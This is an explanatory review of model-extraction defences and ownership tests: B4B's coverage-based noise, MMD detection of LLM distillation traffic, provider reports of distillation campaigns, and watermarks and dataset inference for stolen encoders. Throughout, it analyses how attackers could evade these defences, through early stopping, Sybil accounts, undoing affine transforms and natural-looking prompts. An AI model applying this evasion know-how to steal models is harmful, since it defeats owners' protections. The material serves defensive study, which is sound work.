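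To measure this, B4B divides the space into 4,096 buckets by random projection. In the simplest version, the owner draws 12 random directions and records whether a vector points along or against each one. The 12 yes-or-no answers give 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, each of which is a bucket, and similar vectors tend to share one. The customer's coverage *c* is the fraction of buckets their vectors have reached so far. After 50,000 queries, ordinary tasks such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN covered less than 30% of the buckets. ImageNet images covered 80% after about 100,000 queries.

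B4B then adds random noise to each answer, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma(c)=\lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\,c/\beta}-1\right)$$

The owner chooses the coverage β at which the noise should reach α, and λ keeps it tiny before that. In the main experiments, α = 1, β = 0.8 and λ = 10⁻⁶, which gives:

| Coverage | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.00018 |
| 50% | 0.0056 |
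| 67% | 0.1 |
| 76% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 1 |

Dubiński and colleagues tested B4B on a public ResNet-50 encoder trained on ImageNet with SimSiam. Attackers trained their copies with InfoNCE, and the table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| User | Queries | Without B4B | With B4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | The whole dataset | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Attacker, ImageNet images | 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.7% |
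| Attacker, ImageNet images | 100,000 | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Attacker, images from the web | 100,000 | 64.9% | 41.0% |
| Attacker, two accounts | 2 × 50,000 | | 39.6% |
| Attacker, six accounts | 6 × 16,700 | | 26.6% |

Constant noise could not substantially hinder the attacker without also harming the honest customer. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered performance by less than a point for both. Raising the standard deviation to 10 reduced the attacker's performance to 36.3%, but it also reduced the customer's to 65.1%.

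The fall from 68.1% to 12.0%, which is close to guessing, overstates the protection. An attacker could keep the first 50,000 answers, discard the second half, and be back at 35.7%. Stopping earlier might work even better. Constant noise of 0.1 did almost no harm, so answers remain useful until coverage reaches about two thirds. An attacker could detect that point by sending one image repeatedly and comparing the answers. Repeated queries fill no new buckets, so the attacker could also average the answers to reduce the noise, unless the service gives the same answer every time.

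Attacks that use few queries may escape the defence entirely. StolenEncoder used 2,500 images, which can fill at most 61% of the 4,096 buckets, so at these settings the noise would stay below 0.04. An owner can set β lower, but at 30% the honest customer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 88.1%. The effect of a given amount of noise also depends on the size of an encoder's vectors. For another encoder, DINO, Dubiński and colleagues had to raise α to 1,000.

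Honest customers can also have high coverage. A company building a web search engine sends texts on every subject, so by this measure it looks like an attacker. The accuracy tests covered only tasks with ten classes. Dubiński and colleagues also measured coverage for a task with 118 dog breeds and found that it fell between the coverage of CIFAR-10 and that of the full ImageNet, but this task is still far narrower than a search engine's texts.

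### Several accounts

An attacker could keep each account's coverage low by dividing the images among Sybil accounts. To counter this, B4B changes each account's vectors in a different, secret way, for example by shuffling the numbers, adding constants, or applying a random affine transformation, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. A customer who trains a classifier on one account's vectors loses little accuracy. With affine transformations, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.4% to 90.2%.

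To use two accounts together, the attacker has to send some of the same images through both and learn to convert one set of vectors into the other. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 shared images for this. Two accounts with 50,000 queries each produced a copy with 39.6% accuracy, much better than one account with 100,000 queries but only four percentage points better than one with 50,000. More accounts made the copy worse, because each had to use 10,000 queries on shared images, and splitting 100,000 queries among ten accounts would leave none for other images.

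That limit comes from the fixed total of 100,000 queries. An attacker who can make 50,000 queries on every account gets vectors for 40,000 new images from each, however many accounts there are. Affine transformations are also easy to undo in theory. If the transformations are invertible and there is no noise, the vectors from one account are an affine function of those from the other. With 2,048 numbers per vector, 2,049 shared images are normally enough to solve for that function, using the same kind of linear equations that recover a softmax head. Noise makes the solution less accurate, but there is very little noise while coverage is low.

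Dubiński and colleagues found that converting vectors to strings of zeros and ones was the hardest change to reverse. It lowered accuracy for honest customers by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 points on SVHN.

Affine transformations would cause another problem for companies that sell text encoders. A linear classifier can adapt to any invertible matrix, but a search engine compares the angles between vectors, which a general matrix changes. Shuffling the coordinates or rotating the vectors preserves those angles, so an owner whose customers use the vectors for search would have to restrict B4B to such transformations. These are also affine, so the same equations undo them.

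BESA (2025) and Xiao and colleagues (2026) report stealing encoders despite defences of this kind.

### Detecting attacks on language models from their traffic

Customers of a chat model receive only text, so its owner cannot measure coverage in returned representations. The customers' prompts can still reveal extraction. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, judge prompts in windows of 1,500, which may come from one account or many. Their detector turns each prompt into a vector with a public encoder and checks whether the vectors in a window have the same distribution as those from past honest traffic.

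It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let *k* be a function that is large for similar vectors and small for dissimilar ones. For a window *X* and a batch of honest prompts *Y*,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y)=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

where the bars stand for averages over pairs of different prompts. If similarity averages 0.6 within each group and also 0.6 between them, the result is zero. If it averages only 0.4 between them, the result is 0.4. The detector averages this over 20 batches of honest prompts and raises an alarm if the score is higher than 95% of the scores from comparing honest batches with each other. It therefore needs no examples of attacks.

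Liu, Guo and Dong tested it on 14 pairs of attack and honest traffic, along with other methods that they adapted to the same task. The table gives the share of windows that set off an alarm:

| Method | Honest traffic only | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

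In its original form, PRADA was useless on text. It raised alarms for 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers.

A false alarm rate of 0.3% is low enough to be practical. A service that handles 15 million prompts a day would check 10,000 windows and get about 30 false alarms. But the windows have to be large. In a smaller test with 100 prompts per window, the detector caught only 1.2% of windows in which 5% of queries were attacks. The owner also needs clean records of honest traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of those records, the false alarm rate rose to 62.7%.

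An attacker can choose prompts that look more like those of honest users. In one test, this lowered detection from 84% to 70% when the attacker's prompts made up 5% of a window, but it also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. When the attacker's prompts made up 10% or more, the detector still flagged every window.

The main weakness of these tests is how much the attacker's queries differ from honest users' queries. In some pairs, the attacker's queries come from Wikipedia and the honest users' are film reviews, so the detector may be recognising a change of subject rather than an attack. A general chat service receives prompts on many subjects, so an attacker's would stand out less.

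### The October 2026 benchmark

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested the same detector against attacks with more and less natural prompts. SeqKD takes its prompts from a fixed pool, of which 80% are real users' messages to chatbots and the rest are questions from public datasets. QEDKS starts from three questions and generates about a thousand more from templates and follow-ups. Each attack sent 1,000 queries in batches of 50:

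| Detector | QEDKS batches caught | SeqKD batches caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SEAT, which looks for similar pairs | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| PRADA | 0% | 5% | 25% |

The last column is based on only four honest batches, so PRADA's 25% is a single false alarm. A true rate of 10% or 20% could easily have produced the zeros. The difference between the attacks is much better supported, with 20 batches each. MMD caught every QEDKS batch of the same size, so small batches don't explain why it missed SeqKD. SeqKD takes its prompts from ordinary conversations, so they look like ordinary use. Natural images escape PRADA for much the same reason.

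The benchmark also covers defences that alter the answers to make them less useful for training, the text equivalent of adding noise. ADS and DOGe change how the model generates its text, and Trace Rewriting rewrites the finished answer. The third attack here, SODA, trains the copy to prefer the victim's answers to its own. The table gives the copy's average accuracy on six public tests:

| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
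|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Only ADS against QEDKS made a difference of more than about one point. The attacks may have added little accuracy for the defences to remove. In a separate experiment with another pair of models, SeqKD's copy scored 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000. The copies start from capable public models, and most of their accuracy on these tests probably comes from those models rather than from the victim.

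### What providers have reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on answers from its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

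Anthropic looked at the volume, structure and focus of the prompts, which differed from normal use and concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use. To work out who was responsible, the company compared IP addresses, request metadata and details of the infrastructure behind the requests. It has since built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to find such patterns. The academic detectors use only the content of the queries, so they ignore much of what a provider can see.

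The number of accounts also goes far beyond what researchers have tested, since the largest Sybil attack in the B4B results used six. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, less than half of one 1,500-prompt window, so a detector that examined each account separately would often have too little data. Pooling accounts is also difficult, because an attacker's queries can be mixed with other traffic. The Hacker News reports that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction with unrelated customers' requests.

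OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task, which customers don't normally see. OpenAI says the operators obtained the reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking its encryption or entering its databases. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July.

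The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies, including the three in Anthropic's report, and describes methods that would weaken most of the defences above. The companies send requests through cloud providers and resellers that obscure who the user is, and switch routes automatically when one is blocked. They also check the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures, which would help them notice added noise or rewritten text. They spread their requests over several providers and platforms, so no single provider or platform sees all the traffic.

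## Testing whether a suspect model is a stolen copy

When attackers spread their queries over many accounts and providers, an owner may learn of the theft only when a suspiciously similar model comes on the market. The owner is then in the attacker's former position, sending queries to a hidden model whose operator decides what to return.

Ownership tests check a suspect model for either a watermark or traces of the victim's training data. A watermark is a secret behaviour that the owner builds into an encoder or its answers, hoping that copies will inherit it. Testing for traces of the training data is called dataset inference. Both methods usually produce a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the suspect were innocent. Most researchers accuse a model when the p-value is below 0.05, so the verdict depends heavily on how the test defines an innocent model.

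How the thief got the copy also matters. An extracted copy has learned only from the victim model's outputs, whereas an insider or a hacker may have taken the weights themselves. Copied weights preserve far more of the victim model, and researchers have tested several watermarks only on copies of this kind.

### Comparing vectors directly

If the suspect returns representations, the owner can send the same images to both encoders and compare the vectors. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan et al., 2022) reports average cosine similarities of 0.39 to 0.95 between a victim encoder and its extracted copies, and below 0.01 between the victim and independently trained encoders.

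A thief can hide the match by shuffling the numbers in every vector in the same way. This lowered the similarity to almost zero, and it doesn't hurt a linear classifier trained on the shuffled vectors. But a shuffled copy of a text encoder can't be used to search documents that the victim has encoded.

### A watermark made from rotations

Dziedzic and colleagues proposed a watermark based on an augmentation that the owner keeps secret. They used rotation, which isn't one of SimCLR's usual augmentations. The owner makes two versions of each training image, one rotated by a random angle between 0 and 180 degrees and the other by an angle between 180 and 360. The owner then trains a small two-layer network to predict from *y* which range the angle came from. The encoder is trained on this task alongside its normal contrastive loss, so *y* comes to contain information about rotation that the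 small network can use.

To test a suspect model, the owner feeds its representations of rotated images into the same small network. The network was about 50% accurate on an independently trained encoder, the same as guessing. It did better on copies made by direct extraction, even when the attacker had never sent a rotated image. On copies made by querying with 50,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 61% to 64%, depending on the loss.

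For CIFAR-10 and 50,000 queries, the paper's t-test gave an effect size of 0.11, a t-value of 15 and a p-value of about 10⁻²¹. The effect size is the difference in accuracy, so the copy's accuracy was about 61%, against 50% for the innocent encoder. The t-value is this difference divided by its standard error (here about 0.007), which measures how much the difference would vary by chance between samples. With 10,000 queries, the effect size was 0.07, and the p-value was still only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

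These p-values are weaker evidence of theft than they seem, because an independently trained encoder could also produce a low one. With a standard error of 0.007, an independently trained encoder that happened to score 52% would have a t-value of about 2.7 and a p-value below 0.01. The owner needs to know how much scores vary among such encoders, but the published comparison includes only one.

The reason the innocent encoder scored 50% is also unclear. Dziedzic and colleagues assume that other encoders would not hold the same information about rotation, but Chen and colleagues found that ordinary SimCLR representations contain information about how far an image has been turned. The small network probably fails on an independent encoder because it was trained on the victim's coordinates, and another encoder arranges its coordinates differently. If so, shuffling the coordinates would hide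 a stolen copy from this test too. The owner could train a new small network for each suspect, but then innocent encoders might also score well.

The watermark also has practical drawbacks. The owner has to train the encoder with it, so adding it to an existing encoder requires expensive retraining. *ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that the watermark lowered a CIFAR-10 encoder's accuracy by 14.9 points, although its inventors had intended it not to affect performance on later tasks. The paper also reports that fine-tuning stolen weights on about 1,000 images was enough to erase the watermark.

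### Dataset inference

Dataset inference needs no watermark, so an owner can use it on an encoder that is already in service. The original version was for classifiers, which tend to place their training images further from their decision boundaries than new images. Copies inherit some of this difference.

Encoders have no decision boundaries, so Dziedzic and colleagues first tried the training loss instead. They passed the suspect's representations through the victim's private projection head, computed the loss for the victim's training images and for other images, and compared the averages. The difference was much weaker than for classifiers. They suspect that encoders overfit less because they are trained on heavily altered views of each image.

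Their later version looks at the whole distribution of the representations:

1. Split the victim's private training images into two parts.
2. Run the first part through the suspect encoder and fit a Gaussian mixture model to the representations. This model describes a cloud of points as a sum of bell-shaped clusters.
3. Run the second part through the suspect, along with images that the victim never trained on but that come from the same source.
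4. Compute how well each representation fits the mixture, and use a t-test to check whether the training images fit better on average.

For *K* clusters, the fit of a representation *y* is its log-likelihood,

$$\log p(y)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(y;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

where π is a cluster's share of the points, μ its centre and Σ its spread. Dziedzic and colleagues used 10 clusters for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 50 for ImageNet. An innocent encoder has seen neither group of images, so both should fit equally well. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of theft, and anything higher is inconclusive.

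| Encoder under test | CIFAR-10 victim | SVHN victim | ImageNet victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | 6 × 10⁻⁸² | 3 × 10⁻¹²⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Extracted copies, four sets of query images | 9 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.040 | 6 × 10⁻⁴¹ to 0.0098 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two independent encoders | 0.30 and 0.37 | 0.48 and 0.62 | 0.075 and 0.54 |

Every copy in the table has a p-value below 0.05, and every encoder that isn't a copy has one above it. Shuffling the copies' vectors made little difference, because the owner fits a new mixture to each suspect model. But the highest p-value for a copy, 0.040, is close to the lowest for an encoder that isn't a copy, 0.075. The p-values also vary in ways that the quality of the copy can't explain. For copies of the ImageNet encoder made with CIFAR-10 images, the p-value was about 10⁻²⁰ with 10,000 queries, 0.092 with 30,000 and 0.0001 with 50,000.

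For the ImageNet encoder, the test used 200,000 training images, about as many as an attacker might send to steal the encoder. An owner who sent them to a competitor's API would be handing over private data. Dziedzic and colleagues therefore imagine an arbitrator, such as law enforcement, with full access to the encoders and the training data. The unseen images must also match the training images closely. SVHN's official training and test images differ too much, so the researchers mixed them and split them again.

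The most serious limitation is that any encoder trained on the same images as the victim should test positive, even if it was not stolen. The victim itself gives the strongest result in the table because it trained on those images. ImageNet is public, so many honest encoders would test positive too. The experiment did not cover this case, because its innocent encoders all trained on other datasets. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Shao and colleagues that found many false positives when an independent encoder had trained on data from a similar distribution. Dataset inference is therefore convincing only if the owner can show that nobody else could have had the images.

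### When the suspect is a classifier

A thief can put a classifier on top of the stolen encoder and sell only the classifier's outputs. The owner then can't see the encoder's representations, and has to design the watermark without knowing the classifier's task. All three watermarks below use a trigger, a secret pattern that the owner adds to an image.

Lv, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SSL-WM*, trained encoders to give nearly the same vector to every image with the trigger. Any classifier on top should then put most of these images in one class, whatever its classes are. The owner measures this with the Shannon entropy, which is high when the answers spread evenly over the classes and low when they concentrate in one:

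$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log_2 p_i,\qquad \text{index}=\frac{\text{median}(H)-H_{\text{trigger}}}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in class *i*, which the owner can estimate by counting labels. The owner computes the entropy *H* for several sets of ordinary images and one set with the trigger. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of these entropies from their median. An index above 3 counts as proof of ownership.

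Suppose a classifier has ten classes, assigns 85% of the images with the trigger to one class, and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The entropy of the assigned classes is about 1.09 bits. If ordinary sets have a median entropy of 3.30 bits and a MAD of 0.02, the index is about 75.

Lv and colleagues tested 22 classifiers built on watermarked encoders, including versions of CLIP and BERT. The index was above 3 for all of them, with a low of 3.67 and an average of 33.5. For 22 classifiers built on clean encoders, it was never above 1.22. The watermark lowered accuracy by 0.41 points on average. Lv and colleagues justify the threshold of 3 by noting that only 0.3% of values in a normal distribution are more than three standard deviations from the mean. However, two of the 22 clean classifiers had an index below −3. An index that low doesn't flag a classifier as stolen, but it suggests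 that extreme values are more common than the normal distribution predicts.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *AWEncoder*, did the opposite and trained the encoder to ignore the trigger, a faint pattern designed to make the clean encoder confuse any image with one chosen picture. The test needs only labels. The pattern changed 68% to 86% of the labels from classifiers built on clean encoders, compared with 4% to 11% for those built on watermarked encoders. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.5 points. However, the innocent encoder in this comparison is the one the pattern was designed to fool. An independently trained encoder might be harder to fool, and would then look stolen.

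### ArmSSL with representations and with scores

ArmSSL allows a more direct comparison of the owner's access levels because Jiang and colleagues designed one watermark for suspects that return either representations or class probabilities. The owner picks a group of similar images, adds a trigger to each, and fine-tunes the encoder so that each image and its triggered version get vectors at right angles. An encoder that wasn't copied from the owner's would give the two nearly the same vector. If the suspect returns representations, the owner measures the angle between the two vectors. If it returns class probabilities, the owner checks whether the trigger shifts them by more than a fixed margin. The test doesn't work if the suspect returns only labels.

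The table gives p-values for SimCLR encoders whose weights a thief has copied:

| Encoder trained on | Owner sees representations | Owner sees a classifier's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 × 10⁻⁵⁸ | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ to 7 × 10⁻¹⁷, over four tasks |
| Imagenette, ten classes from ImageNet | 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁹⁰ to 2 × 10⁻²⁸, over four tasks |
| ImageNet | 1 × 10⁻³⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ to 3 × 10⁻²¹, over six tasks |

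Without access to the representations, the evidence was weaker on some tasks but always easily strong enough to detect a stolen copy. The two tests measure different things, so their p-values are only roughly comparable. The test also needs few images. It used 200 or 500 pairs, and even 20 pairs gave p-values between 10⁻⁷ and 0.018 for the Imagenette encoder.

With the watermark, accuracy on later tasks fell by about 0.3 points for the CIFAR-10 encoder and by an average of 1.1 points for the ImageNet encoders. But accuracy rose by 12.6 points when the Imagenette encoder was used to read house numbers, which suggests that accuracy can vary between training runs by much more than the watermark reduces it.

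ArmSSL's test for false accusations is stricter than those of the other image watermarks. Jiang and colleagues trained 64 encoders without the watermark, some with the same data and settings as the victim, and ArmSSL flagged none as stolen. With 0 out of 64, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence.

A thief who suspects a watermark may look for it. Lv and colleagues reported that several tools for finding hidden triggers failed on SSL-WM. But a newer tool, DECREE, relies on all images with the trigger getting similar vectors, and Jiang and colleagues found that it detected SSL-WM in all 64 watermarked encoders. ArmSSL scatters these vectors among those of ordinary images, and DECREE detected it in only 8 of 64. An attacker who knew the trigger, the images and the whole procedure could remove ArmSSL on two tasks, but accuracy fell by about 20%.

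All of these results are for copied weights, including weights the thief has fine-tuned or pruned. In extraction, the attacker's query images don't contain the trigger, so the copy is unlikely to learn the response to it. Dziedzic and colleagues chose rotations over triggers partly for this reason, and Lv and colleagues leave extraction to future work.

### Watermarks for text embeddings

Watermarks for text embeddings are designed from the start to detect extraction. The owner changes some of the vectors before returning them, without changing the encoder itself. In the experiments below, researchers watermarked vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, trained a BERT copy on them, and tested whether the copy had learned the watermark.

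Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *RegionMarker*, trace the approach to EmbMarker, which uses a list of moderately common words as triggers. When a text contains them, the service mixes a secret vector *w* into the normal vector *e*. The basic formula is

$$e'=\frac{(1-\lambda)\,e+\lambda\,w}{\lVert(1-\lambda)\,e+\lambda\,w\rVert}$$

where λ sets the strength. If *e* = (1, 0), *w* = (0, 1) and λ = 0.2, the customer receives about (0.97, 0.24). This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the original, so it remains useful, but its similarity to *w* has risen from 0 to 0.24.

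To test a suspect model, the owner sends it texts with and without the trigger words and measures how similar each returned vector is to *w*. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then gives the probability that the two sets of similarities would differ at least this much if they came from the same distribution.

Researchers soon found how to estimate and remove a single secret vector, so WARDEN uses several lists of trigger words, each with its own vector. Rewording the texts still weakened schemes that rely on trigger words. Another scheme, WET, avoids triggers by applying a secret linear transformation to every vector, but its test failed after attackers shortened or rearranged the vectors.

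RegionMarker uses a text's meaning, instead of trigger words, to decide whether to watermark its embedding. It reduces each embedding to four numbers, divides that space into 16 regions, and adds a secret vector to embeddings in about a fifth of the regions. A reworded text usually stays in the same region. Each secret vector is the embedding of a chosen text, so the test depends less on the numbers in an embedding keeping their original order. On film reviews and emails, Yang and colleagues obtained p-values below 0.05 after every attack they tried.

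*From Essence to Defense* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SemMark, which also uses regions, but a small neural network produces a different watermark for each text, so there is no shared vector to remove. Unusual texts get a stronger watermark, which disturbs the overall distribution less. The watermarked vectors were 94% to 97% similar to the originals, and the accuracy of classifiers trained on them stayed within half a point. The p-values were below 10⁻⁶ on all four datasets, with and without attacks.

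Li and colleagues also discovered a flaw in using regions with a fixed secret vector. They ran such a test on copies trained on vectors with no watermark at all:

| Test on a copy without a watermark | Film reviews | News (MIND) | News (AG News) | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed secret vector | p < 0.01 | p < 10⁻¹⁰ | p < 10⁻⁴ | p < 10⁻¹⁰ |
| SemMark's own watermarks | p > 0.71 | p > 0.46 | p > 0.46 | p > 0.17 |

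The fixed vector led to a false accusation every time. Texts in the same region have similar meanings, so their vectors are naturally closer to or further from a given vector than those of other texts. Requiring the similarity to be higher inside the region would have prevented only two of the four errors. SemMark avoids the problem by training its network to keep every watermark about equally similar to the text's own vector.

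RegionMarker also compares regions using fixed vectors, so it may have the same flaw. The main results of Yang and colleagues cover only copies trained on watermarked vectors, so they can't show how often the test gives a false positive. They also run one test per secret region and keep the lowest p-value. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate and the errors are independent, using three regions raises the overall rate to about 14%. SemMark's results for copies without a watermark are better evidence, but they cover one type of copy on four datasets and don't include a false-positive rate for independently built encoders.

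### What a positive test proves

Even a small false-positive rate matters when an owner tests many suspects. Suppose one of 40 competing encoders is stolen, and the test always detects a copy but also flags 5% of innocent models. It will flag about three encoders, so each flagged encoder has only a one in three chance of being the stolen one. A threshold much lower than 0.05 would help, but only if the p-values are accurate for innocent models, and the fixed-vector test gave some innocent models p-values below 10⁻¹⁰.

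Watermarks have an advantage over dataset inference when competitors train on similar data, because even companies that collect the same web pages are unlikely to choose the same secret pattern by chance. But the owner must be able to prove that their secret came first. Lv and colleagues found that someone with the encoder could construct a different trigger that passed an earlier watermark's test 92% of the time, and then claim to be the owner. Depositing the original trigger and the test procedure with a third party before releasing the encoder would make such a claim harder to sustain.

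A valid watermark result shows that the suspect model was derived from the victim, but a derived model isn't always stolen. Some owners publish collections of vectors, as Cohere did, and a model that a company trained on a watermarked collection might test positive. The test doesn't show whether that training broke a licence.

How much an owner can prove also depends on what the suspect returns:

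| Test | What the owner needs from the suspect | Copies that researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation watermark | Representations | Trained on the victim's answers |
| Dataset inference | Representations of many private training images | Trained on the victim's answers |
| EmbMarker, WARDEN, RegionMarker, SemMark | Text vectors | Trained on the victim's answers |
| ArmSSL | Representations or class probabilities | Copied weights |
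| SSL-WM, AWEncoder | Labels | Copied weights |

None of these experiments covers a thief who extracts an encoder through its API and then sells only a classifier's predictions. An owner facing such a thief might do better to seek more access, for example by asking a court to let an expert run the encoder inside the suspect's product. The expert could then use the tests that require its representations.
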